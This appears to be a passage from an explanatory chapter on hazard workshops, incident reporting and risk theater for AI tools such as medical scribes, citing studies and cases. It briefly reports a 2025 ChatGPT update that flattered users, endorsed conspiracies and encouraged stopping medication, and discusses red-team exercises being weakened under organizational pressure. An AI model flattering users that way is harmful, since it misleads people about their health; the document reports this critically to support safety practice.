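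The most common reason staff don't report errors may be that correcting them is quick and routine. A doctor who sees an invented examination in a draft can delete it in three seconds, while a report takes several minutes. Correcting drafts is part of the job, so hardly anyone thinks of a correction as an incident. But a doctor who is running late may miss the same error the next day, so corrected errors can warn of a hazard before anyone is harmed.

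Software can collect many of these warnings without a form. If the scribe keeps each draft, the practice or the supplier can compare it with the signed note and list what doctors most often add or delete. Random checks against recordings would still be needed to find errors that doctors overlooked, as would staff reports to explain why an error mattered. Any form that staff fill in should include a question about whether AI was involved, with "not sure" as an option, so that they can answer without having worked out the cause.

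### Investigating one case

Surgeons have long held *morbidity and mortality conferences*, where they review bad outcomes and discuss what to change, without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of meeting for errors and near misses that involve AI, including cases where the AI's part is plausible but uncertain.

Their proposal divides the work between the person who saw the problem and an investigator. The clinician records what only they know:

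- the situation and the AI tool they were using
- what they gave the tool and what it produced
- what a safe answer would have been
- what harm followed or could have followed

The investigator then looks for the software's version and settings, the source of its data, and any logs, and considers whether existing checks should have caught the error. The clinician can file a report without this information. If the investigator can't find it, the reviewers continue without it and record the missing evidence as a weakness of the organization.

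For a scribe, the missing evidence will often be the recording, which the practice may already have deleted. The practice should at least make sure that filing a report stops any automatic deletion for that consultation.

The reviewers classify each case by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care, and corrective action. One illustrative case in the paper involves methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week and that can kill them if taken daily. A new patient's records give a dose but no frequency, and she asks for a refill with daily dosing because that is the instruction on her pill bottle.

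| Part | The methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records and a wrong instruction on the bottle |
| Mechanism | The AI accepts the instruction and misses a well-known danger. |
| Effect on care | It recommends a daily dose, which could poison the patient if the doctor agrees. |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on the frequency, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills |

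Separating the trigger from the mechanism is useful because they need different remedies. The clinic could require complete records before any refill, which would help even if it stopped using the AI. The automatic check would help even when the records are bad. Every review must also name an owner for the correction and set a deadline.

Two reviewers classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 parts. This is weak evidence, because the cases were invented and the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's four authors. Nobody has yet tried the procedure in a working clinic. Mui and colleagues also point out that reviewers see only cases in which someone recognized that AI was involved, a bias that no meeting can remove.

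### Adding reports together

Combined reports can reveal failures that no single case shows. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue for systems in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they meet a condition set in advance. The administrator can be the developer, an organization that uses the product, or an outsider such as a government agency.

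In their example, a hospital group using a scribe collects doctors' comments along with the drafts and the doctors' edits. The combined reports might show that the scribe tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take medicines on a schedule. The hospital could then tell the supplier and warn its doctors about that kind of note. A doctor who saw two such errors in a month would probably have put them down to chance.

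The administrator also has to allow for chance. If a group of practices usually gets six reports a month about its scribe, and the reports are independent of one another, it will get twelve or more in about one month out of fifty even when nothing has changed. A rule to investigate at twelve would cause few false alarms of this kind. But a new reminder to file reports could also push the count that high, so the administrator should first check whether staff have started reporting a larger share of the problems they see.

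Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different products, so they are much more useful for finding out what can happen than for assessing one product.

Users of popular chatbots sometimes report hazards informally on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI, which had not identified the problem in its tests before release, withdrew the update about a week later. But this failure affected nearly all users, and their posts about it were funny or shocking. Dai and colleagues doubt that a subtler failure affecting a small group would spread in the same way. Posts about an AI scribe leaving the second of two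 inhalers out of a note, for example, are unlikely to be widely shared.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried to find less prominent complaints. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. The model then helped sort these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The growing concerns included AI agents that breach people's privacy or security, employers that adopt AI before it is ready, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

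The researchers tested the filter on 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. In this sample, 70% of the accepted posts were about AI harm, so about 170,000 of all 575,000 accepted posts may be irrelevant. They report that the filter caught 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure applies only to their evenly split sample. One of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If 2% of all rejected posts were relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught about 80% of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single post, but 97% is probably too high for the full collection.

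Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than the general public, and Rowe and colleagues don't treat their posts as representative. The filter also rejects any post that doesn't explicitly mention an AI tool, so, like a hospital's form, it misses people who were harmed by AI without knowing it. A medical practice can best use a collection like this to find hazards to ask about, since the posts can't show whether the practice's own scribe has the same faults.

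### Starbucks and the miscounted milk

In a recent case outside medicine, frontline staff complained about an AI tool before their company decided to withdraw it, though it is hard to tell how much the complaints influenced the decision. In September 2025, Starbucks introduced an app that counted milk, syrups and other supplies when an employee pointed a tablet at the shelves. According to GeekWire's *Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory tool and left a Seattle-area startup blindsided* (2026), the app went to all 11,300 of the company's own stores in North America and was supposed to cut an hour's work to ten or twelve minutes.

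The supplier, NomadGo, advertised the app as 99% accurate. Ten café workers and managers told Reuters that it frequently miscounted, confused similar kinds of milk or missed items altogether (Cunningham, *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, January 2026). Starbucks replied that the app had made products more available but didn't say by how much. Starbucks withdrew the app in May.

The 99% figure and the complaints can both be accurate. The figure came from controlled tests, according to GeekWire. In stores, reflections in shiny refrigerators made the app count milk twice, and poor Wi-Fi wiped out half-finished counts. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, told Rogelberg (2026) in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that if the app counted too many of a product, the store received too few. He said the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate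 over time."

Starbucks has given more than one reason for the withdrawal. It told Cunningham in May that it wanted to standardize how its stores count inventory. A week later it emphasized to Rogelberg that it listens closely to employees' feedback, and in July it told GeekWire that the tool had fallen short and the company had listened. NomadGo's chief executive blamed a change in leadership and strategy. The employees' complaints may have been decisive, or Starbucks may have found them a welcome explanation for something it wanted to do anyway. Settling the question would require the internal reports and their dates.

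This was also an easy case for frontline reporting, because an employee could see the bottle on the shelf and the wrong number on the tablet, and could tell that the app was at fault. Even so, Starbucks did not tell NomadGo that it was ending the program until early April, about seven months after the launch.

A workshop with one person each from Starbucks and NomadGo might have found at least one of the faults before the launch. NomadGo needed up to six weeks to retrain the app for new packaging, such as holiday cups, but its developers sometimes learned of a new design only when it was already on the shelves. Starbucks knew well in advance when its holiday cups would arrive.

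## Language models as aids in hazard workshops

If a supplier won't send anyone to a hazard workshop, a medical practice might ask a chatbot instead. A language model can fill in a worksheet in minutes, and its training data describe far more accidents than any nurse or receptionist has seen. In tests, models have produced long lists of hazards at very low cost, but many of the entries were wrong or too vague to act on. The benefit seems to depend on whether staff see the model's list before or after they write their own.

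### Teams with and without an AI tool

Jarod Govers, Sanja Šćepanović and Daniele Quercia tested AI assistance with teams in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They first held five workshops in which 28 people helped to design an AI tool for an online whiteboard. An early version posted an idea every few minutes, which participants found intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked, and could give a hint of a few words, write out a risk, group the notes on the board or look up related incidents.

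The researchers then ran ten workshops with 54 other people. Six teams discussed a companion chatbot for emotional support, and four discussed a system that monitors kidney patients and helps to allocate transplants. Half of the teams had the tool. They brainstormed in one of three ways:

- **Futures Wheel:** The team writes a trend in the middle of the board, such as companion chatbots becoming mainstream, and asks what would happen next. It then asks what would follow from each answer, and repeats this once more.
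- **Empathy mapping:** The team picks two people whom the system affects, one easy to relate to and one not, and writes down what each of them sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.
- **Free-form:** The team starts with a blank board. Only chatbot teams used this method.

Every team ended by sorting its ideas into benefits and risks and proposing mitigations. The teams with the tool produced more of everything.

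| System | Type of idea | With the tool | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Benefits | 68 | 29 | +134% |
| Chatbot | Risks | 96 | 80 | +20% |
| Chatbot | Mitigations | 78 | 54 | +44% |
| Chatbot | All | 242 | 163 | +48% |
| Kidney system | Benefits | 33 | 27 | +22% |
| Kidney system | Risks | 46 | 42 | +10% |
| Kidney system | Mitigations | 59 | 29 | +103% |
| Kidney system | All | 138 | 98 | +41% |

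Govers and colleagues report an overall gain of 22% for the kidney system, but their own counts give 41%, and 22% matches the gain for benefits alone. The risk counts matter most for a hazard workshop, and they show the smallest gains. The kidney teams with the tool also had more members than those without it (14 versus 11) and identified fewer risks per person (3.3 versus 3.8). Only one team tried each combination of system, method and tool, so one talkative group could account for much of the difference.

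Five raters from an online panel of 90 scored the quality of each idea. All 90 used AI regularly and worked in law or AI engineering. For the chatbot, teams with the tool produced ideas that scored higher on six of eight measures, including plausibility and the severity of the risks, but were no more unusual or imaginative. For the kidney system, the scores differed little, although the risks from teams with the tool were more specific to the system and their mitigations seemed slightly more effective.

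Plausibility is an easy test for a language model to pass, because language models are especially good at writing plausible text. Nobody checked the ideas against real failures. The torpedo experiment avoided this problem by scoring teams on risks that people had missed in a historical case. Researchers could do something similar with AI incidents that happened after the model's training data ended, so that the model couldn't repeat them from its training data.

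Govers and colleagues report a clear advantage for the structured methods over free-form brainstorming. Their plausibility ratings support this for empathy mapping, whose risks for the chatbot averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for free-form. Risks from the Futures Wheel averaged 3.69 for immediate effects and 3.32 for the most distant ones. A long chain of consequences ought to sound less certain, so the lower rating isn't necessarily a fault. A practice could try empathy mapping without any software, by writing down what a patient sees and hears when the doctor switches on the scribe.

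The researchers also noticed that people listed more long-term and society-wide risks, while the tool's suggestions were mostly about errors the model could make. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the tool. Teams used it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that under pressure they became "less critical of what the tool said".

After the chatbot workshops, people who had used the tool felt more confident about assessing risks (3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.03) and less anxious. They were also more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or relative. The kidney teams showed no such change. A pre-mortem usually makes people less confident in a plan, at least until they start listing solutions. The teams with the tool had listed more solutions, but nobody had carried any of them out, and there is no evidence that the extra confidence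 was justified.

The participants were all volunteers from universities and companies in Cambridge, Oxford and London. They spent less than two hours imagining that they worked for the developer, and none of them would have to use the system afterwards. The study is therefore a fair guide to what a tool adds to a group of educated outsiders, but a weaker guide to what it would add in a practice whose receptionist knows things that neither the volunteers nor the model could know.

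### Learning from past incidents

A model can also remind people of what has gone wrong elsewhere. An early tool, AHA! (2023), took a description of a planned AI system and generated short stories about how the system's failures might harm different people. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), which built on the idea, reports that AHA!'s developers evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers.

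Wang and colleagues built Farsight, a tool that worked inside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. It showed news articles about related incidents and generated possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user could edit. They tested it with 42 people who were building AI applications. After using Farsight, participants were better at identifying harms on their own, and they thought more about the people who would use the application and about indirect harms.

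This result is more encouraging than a longer list, because it suggests that people learned something they could use without the tool. It also matters because people often don't consider harms when they write instructions for a model. In an earlier design study with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually did. Most of Farsight's developers also worked for Google, and their study measured how well people envisioned harms, not whether the harms later occurred.

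Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tackled a harder question: when does a past incident tell you anything about a new product? Their system draws on 2,034 recorded incidents. It compares each one with the product on eight attributes, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users, and also compares the wording of the two descriptions. The score is:

score = σ(β1m1 + … + β8m8 + βt × text similarity + b)

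Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that attribute and 0 if they don't. The β values are learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For an email marketing product, the system retrieved a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler search that compared only the wording returned an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge.

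The language model GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's choice to the simpler search's in 86% of 246 comparisons. But RiskLens had learned from relevance ratings supplied by GPT-4o, so this result partly measures how well RiskLens learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which somewhat reduces this concern.

Twenty-one people, including graduate students and researchers, drew up plans for assessing a product's risks, then revised them after using RiskLens. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures. There was no control group and only the participants rated the plans, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the extra hour spent on the plans. One participant said the incidents "made my decision feel more defensible", but this doesn't show that the decision was right.

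The participants' objections were more informative. One pointed out that an incident in which data was used without consent may not apply to a company that has its users' consent. Tang and colleagues added 13 attributes in response, including existing safeguards, the country and how the failure happened.

Even so, the most useful lesson may come from an incident that looks nothing like the new product. Starbucks' inventory app struggled partly because its supplier learned too late about new packaging. A practice could have the same trouble if its doctors start prescribing a new drug and nobody tells the scribe's supplier to add the name. RiskLens would probably rank the Starbucks case low for a scribe, because the two products differ in technology, field and users. Even in the expanded version, a match in how the failure happened counts for less than half as much as a match in the technical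 setting, so someone at the workshop has to ask what the two situations have in common.

### Worksheets written by a model

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) went further and let models do the hazard analysis themselves. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, they gave four models the same engineering diagram of pipes and instruments and asked each for a full HAZOP worksheet. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense.

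A worksheet can therefore look much like an expert's and still be mostly wrong. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet. At those rates, 6 to 13 would be valid, and a team would have to find and discard the other 21 to 28. An engineer who knows the plant might do this quickly. Doctors with a new scribe would find it harder, because they don't yet know how the product can fail.

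The safeguards were also a problem because most were procedures, such as telling an operator to check something. A model asked about a scribe would probably keep suggesting that the clinician review the note, a check the practice already relies on too heavily.

Careful instructions may help language models identify hazards. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* warns that simply asking a model for hazards tends to produce inconsistently structured answers. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) broke the analysis of a portable water production system into several steps and gave the model worked examples. Experts on the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the model as support for the early stages of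 a HAZOP, but still see a need for caution.

Results for STPA are just as mixed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models completed parts of the analysis with high accuracy in software the researchers had built. Siddique (2026) describes a separate test in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another method on their own. Both models produced a lot of text quickly, but they failed to consider the system as a whole or to build on their earlier answers. That is a serious weakness in STPA, because each step depends on the one before.

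Newer models are better than the ones these researchers used, so a practice that tried this today would probably get fewer invalid rows. But even a much better model can't identify which letters nobody at the practice reads unless someone provides that information.

The strongest argument for using a model is the breadth of hazards it can help identify. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to help apply a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. The researchers identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses those groups might suffer and 1,159 hazards. Analyzing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not otherwise have expected some of the hazards, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

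Reading 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours, so the researchers had the model merge similar ones, under supervision, until 50 remained. Some of the 50 are missing features rather than hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard. Others combine separate problems. One entry covers both trails in ecologically sensitive areas and trails in dangerous conditions, but the first threatens plants and the second threatens hikers, so a fix for one might not help with the other. The paper argues for the approach from this one exercise and doesn't compare the resulting list with one from human experts.

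### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

A model that helps with a hazard analysis can introduce hazards. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool for STPA and then used STPA to examine such tools. The failures they describe include citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, writing a requirement too vague to test ("the system should be safe") and keeping no record of which model wrote what. Someone might also email a report that still contains errors the software has flagged.

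Their main remedy is to use ordinary code to enforce completeness. For every action by every controller, the code creates four blank entries, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Other code checks the report for vague wording and unverified standards. If a report fails these checks, the tool can't email it unless an engineer gives a reason for overriding the block.

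This is a sensible division of labor, but the blank entries cover only the controllers and actions that the model listed. Anyone left off that list will also be absent from the finished table, as in a human team's analysis.

Tetteh and colleagues also wrote 29 principles for such tools and tested whether models could rediscover them by analyzing the tool's design. A stronger pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair recovered 15, which suggests that some of the weaknesses in older tests will fade as models improve. They report that one striking early result disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings. A practice that runs the same request twice may also get two different lists.

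### Who writes the first list

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that the order of work matters more than the quality of the model. People who start from a model's list tend to think in its categories. They spend most of their time checking its entries instead of looking for new ones, and they doubt any hazard the model didn't mention. A manager who sees the model finish in minutes may also allow less time for the whole job.

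Siddique gives each effect an illustrative value. The reviewers can still think of 80% of the hazards, spend 30% of their effort looking for new ones, keep 70% of those they find, and have 60% of the usual time. The product of these values is about 0.10. Reviewers who would have found 85% of the hazards on their own would then find only about 9% of those the model missed.

Let h be the share of hazards the staff would find alone and m the share the model would find. The share found then depends on the order:

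- Model first, with staff reviewing: m + (1 − m) × 0.10 × h
- Staff first, with the model looking for gaps: h + (1 − h) × 0.49 × m
- Separate lists, merged afterward: h + (1 − h) × m

The 0.49 in the second formula reflects two more guesses by Siddique, that the model finds 30% fewer hazards if it sees the staff's list first and that the staff accept 70% of its suggestions. The third formula is simpler than Siddique's, which involves three analysts and subtracts hazards that everyone would miss. The first column of results uses Siddique's values for h and m. The other columns assume that staff find 35% of hazards, which is closer to what staff in the healthcare workshops seem to have found.

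| Order of work | Staff 85%, model 65% | Staff 35%, model 35% | Staff 35%, model 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 85% | 35% | 35% |
| Model first | 68% | 37% | 66% |
| Staff first | 90% | 46% | 56% |
| Separate lists | 95% | 58% | 77% |

With Siddique's figures, starting from the model's list is worse than using no model, but only because the staff are very good at finding hazards. If they find only a third of the hazards, starting from the model's list does no harm on average, and if the model is good enough, starting with its list is better than starting with the staff's. Making the two lists separately gives the best result in every column because neither list narrows the other.

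Siddique makes clear that none of these percentages comes from an experiment. The third formula is optimistic because people and models will miss some of the same hazards. Siddique cites some related evidence that AI can make people's work worse. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. An experiment comparing the three orders of work on the same system would be more useful than another test of a model working alone.

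In the meantime, separate lists are easy to try. Someone can generate the model's list before the meeting and keep it closed until the staff have written theirs, as with any prepared worksheet. Participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops also tended to prefer this order, and one said that nobody on their team wanted to use the tool until they had come up with their own ideas. Marking which hazards came from the model would also help because, as Siddique points out, two worksheets can look identical even though people thought hard about one and merely approved the other.

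### Grouping and rating

Models seem most welcome after people have written down their ideas. Teams in the brainstorming study consistently used the tool to group their notes, and several people wanted it to do more of the clerical work. Grouping can hide a rare but serious hazard under a broad heading, as nearly happened with the hikers. The person who wrote each note should check where it ended up, which takes a few minutes.

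Rating risks is a poorer use of a model. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks consistently lower than professionals did. The professionals may have been too cautious, since workshop teams sometimes expect worse injuries than staff later report. But a practice that relies on a model's low rating may dismiss a hazard before anyone has investigated it. The model also lacks local data, such as how often the Monday clinic runs late.

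## Why some exercises change nothing, and how to tell

A list of hazards protects people only if someone changes something because of it. A medical practice can hold a careful workshop and still launch its AI scribe with the same date, settings and appointments it had planned. That is the right decision if the plan was sound. But the workshop was *risk theater* if the practice would have gone ahead whatever hazards the participants found.

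An exercise is risk theater if no result would have delayed, changed or stopped the deployment. It is best to check this before the workshop, because afterward anyone can say that a really serious finding would have stopped the launch.

Suppose the practice thinks there is a 20% chance that its scribe has a serious flaw. Suppose also that a sound scribe would save it £20,000 and a flawed one would cost it £60,000.

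| What the practice does | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Launches without a workshop | 0.8 × £20,000 − 0.2 × £60,000 | £4,000 |
| Holds a workshop that would find a third of such flaws, and cancels if it finds one | 0.8 × £20,000 − 0.133 × £60,000 | £8,000 |
| Holds a workshop that would find every such flaw, but launches anyway | 0.8 × £20,000 − 0.2 × £60,000 | £4,000 |

The mediocre workshop is worth £4,000 minus the cost of staff time, while the perfect one is worth nothing. An exercise can therefore fail either because it couldn't have found the problem or because nobody would have acted on what it found.

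### Plans written to reassure

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the sociologist Lee Clarke found an extreme case of such planning in Valdez, where the Alaskan pipeline ends. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls discovering in the public library that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

In one scenario from the oil industry's plans, 4,000 barrels would spill, skimmers would collect 1,000 of them, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, for a total recovery rate of about 62%. Clarke would count 20% as a success and knew of no open-water spill where anyone had achieved it. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where cleanup can work, and applied them to large spills with little change.

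Clarke called such plans *fantasy documents* and wrote a 1999 book about them, *Mission Improbable*. They promise more than anyone can deliver and serve mainly to convince people that experts have a danger under control. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, picks out the US Postal Service's plan for operating after a nuclear war, which members of Congress questioned by asking who would be left to write letters.

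People can write a fantasy document without lying. According to Guillén, Clarke traces these documents to conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, consultants and protesters, not to scheming by a few executives. For example, two enthusiastic doctors at a medical practice might try the scribe for a month and check every draft, so the safety case states that clinicians will check every draft. The practice then applies this assumption to all its doctors, including those who run late every Monday and may not have time to check.

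*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) explains why organizations might keep doing this even when no disaster is likely. *Safety work* is whatever an organization does mainly to manage safety, such as risk assessments and audits. The *safety of work* is whether people get hurt. Because the safety of work is very hard to measure, organizations use evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, although it may also prevent injuries.

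In a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (2020), Provan and Rae gave three reasons for doing safety work: to show outsiders that the organization is safe, to show its own people that it cares, and to keep a management system running. Provan mentioned a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Rae said it was very hard to show that any particular risk assessment had changed anything fundamental, though he accepted that safety work sometimes makes a big difference.

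Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that safety professionals often could not say what their tasks were meant to achieve, and that line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The receptionist who has to fill in the practice's hazard log is unlikely to have more influence than safety professionals do.

### Exercises that hide a problem

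An exercise can also leave an organization worse informed than before. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call an activity *probatively blind* if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They looked for examples in the official reports on four accidents.

Some activities could not have found the problem. After batteries failed on two Boeing 787s in January 2013, investigators found that the manufacturer had set its battery scanners too coarsely to show the defects they were meant to detect. The safety assessment had estimated that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both failures happened within the first 52,000 hours.

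In other cases, people got a warning and explained it away. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested whether the cement sealing the well would hold. Pressure in the pipe should have stayed down, but it rose. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", repeated the test on a different pipe and accepted that result. A medical practice would make a similar mistake if its AI scribe left out a patient's allergy in a trial, the supplier blamed the microphone, and everyone counted only the second attempt.

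The third case is the closest to a hazard workshop. In February 2009, the Australian government announced that it would pay to insulate private homes. At a meeting that month, industry representatives told officials that installers in New Zealand had died while fitting foil insulation. The program office held two risk workshops in March and finished its risk register in April. Early versions of the project plan had covered training, competence and workplace safety, but the register did not. Between October 2009 and February 2010, four installers died, two of them electrocuted while fastening foil with metal staples.

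Rae and Alexander conclude that the risk assessment "effectively destroyed previous awareness of a safety issue". They report that officials treated the July 1 start date as fixed and that no electrical trades were represented at the February meeting. The outside consultants later testified that they had only facilitated the process and relied on the department to know the risks, while the department's staff testified that they had relied on the consultants as experts.

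Rae and Alexander chose these four disasters with hindsight and present their explanations as hypotheses. They did not look for similar workshops at programs where nobody died. Rae also co-wrote both studies of safety work above, so much of this theory comes from a small group of researchers.

Their working criterion for blindness in the accident reports was that an activity was meant to provide information but changed nobody's beliefs. A good inspection of a sound battery would also meet that criterion. A better test is whether the inspection would have changed beliefs if the battery had been bad. The coarse scanner fails this test because it would have shown the same picture, while a sharp scanner passes even if it never finds a defect.

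### Red teaming as "security theater"

Critics have made the same charge against developers' own testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises, on systems such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat. All six found harmful or risky behavior, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

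The six cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if a third of all red-teaming exercises stopped a release, six chosen at random would all fail to do so about 9% of the time. The sample is also skewed, because a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report on it. And stopping a release is only one way to pass the test. Developers proposed or made changes to reduce the harms, although they often gave too few details for an outsider to judge whether the changes worked. Feffer and colleagues add that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. However, outsiders could not see how much these findings affected the decision to release.

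Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, and in four cases it came just before release. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team, testing weather software, paused the sensors that fed the AI. The team's leaders were furious and ordered it to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

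The testers were often too junior to object. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another organization's red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testing was too narrow to find much. One expert described testing a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive words. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes AI red teaming more broadly for concentrating on technical flaws in models.

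There were exceptions. One team testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counselor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress. The sample is small and young (average age 26), and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, so it can't show how common such pressure is, in China or elsewhere. But a nurse whose employer has already announced a launch date would recognize the pressures these testers describe.

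### Why organizations settle for theater

Timing probably matters most. A workshop held before a practice signs a contract can lead it to choose another product, or to insist that the supplier keep each draft for comparison with the signed note. After it signs, those choices are expensive or gone, and the cheapest remaining action is to remind doctors to check their drafts. Rae and Alexander suggest that people also look less hard for problems when they have no time or money to fix them. A practice that can't hold its workshop before signing could ask for a trial period with a right to cancel.

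Choosing a leader is harder. If the partner who chose the scribe leads the workshop, staff may hold back, as they often do when reporting errors. An outsider has less to defend but usually can't postpone the launch. Feffer and colleagues describe the same dilemma in red teaming, where internal teams may never recommend blocking a release and external teams often lack the power to block one. An outsider could lead the session if a partner with authority over the launch agrees beforehand to answer each recommendation in writing.

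Findings also get weaker as people summarize them. In the Australian insulation program, substantive discussions about safety, including the deaths in New Zealand, became short entries about training. A nurse might say that doctors have no time to read drafts on Mondays, and the hazard log might record this as "Staff training: ongoing", assigned to the whole practice. Someone reading that entry couldn't tell what was wrong, and no particular person would have to fix it.

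Fear of lawsuits gives people another reason to be vague. If a practice writes that its doctors will probably stop reading the drafts and launches anyway, a patient's lawyer may later use that sentence as proof that it knew the risk. A similar worry may have led some of the engineers Martelaro and colleagues approached to decline interviews. But a practice with no record may have to explain why it never looked for hazards. The safest entry, both legally and medically, is probably one that states the hazard plainly and records what the practice did about it.

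Finally, a company can satisfy a rule that requires a document by writing the document and changing nothing else. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety, "but we'll aim to be the second least." The engineer reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that being the safest would mean giving customers a worse experience.

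### What the rules require of deployers

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties on organizations that use high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, education and access to essential public services. These organizations must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

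Article 27 adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must complete one before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment describes:

- how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it may affect and how it could harm them
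- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then notifies the authorities of the result. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer has to stop, so an organization could describe a serious danger accurately, send in the form and go ahead. Other laws might still prevent the deployment, and having to name the people at risk may make some managers reconsider.

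None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the new dates cover deployers as well as suppliers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons.

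Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) lists a later date, August 2, 2030, for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied only to systems already in use or on the market before the high-risk duties began, so a public body buying a new system should not rely on it. Cooley also explains that suppliers can keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if it was on the market before the deadline and its design does not change materially. This gives suppliers, and perhaps their customers, a reason to act before the deadline.

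Deployers do have one duty now, which is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the level of risk. Until July, they had to *ensure* a sufficient level of understanding. Either a hazard workshop or a slideshow would be a reasonable way to meet the new, weaker duty.

The Act does not apply to an English practice unless the practice has some connection with the EU. Even a practice in Dublin would probably not need a fundamental rights impact assessment for an AI scribe, because note-taking is not on the list of stand-alone high-risk uses and Article 27 does not cover AI that is high-risk only as part of a medical device.

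ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. It covers when to do an assessment, whom to consider, how to record the result and how to connect it to the organization's other risk management. The standard is voluntary, and because it contains recommendations rather than requirements, an organization can't fail it.

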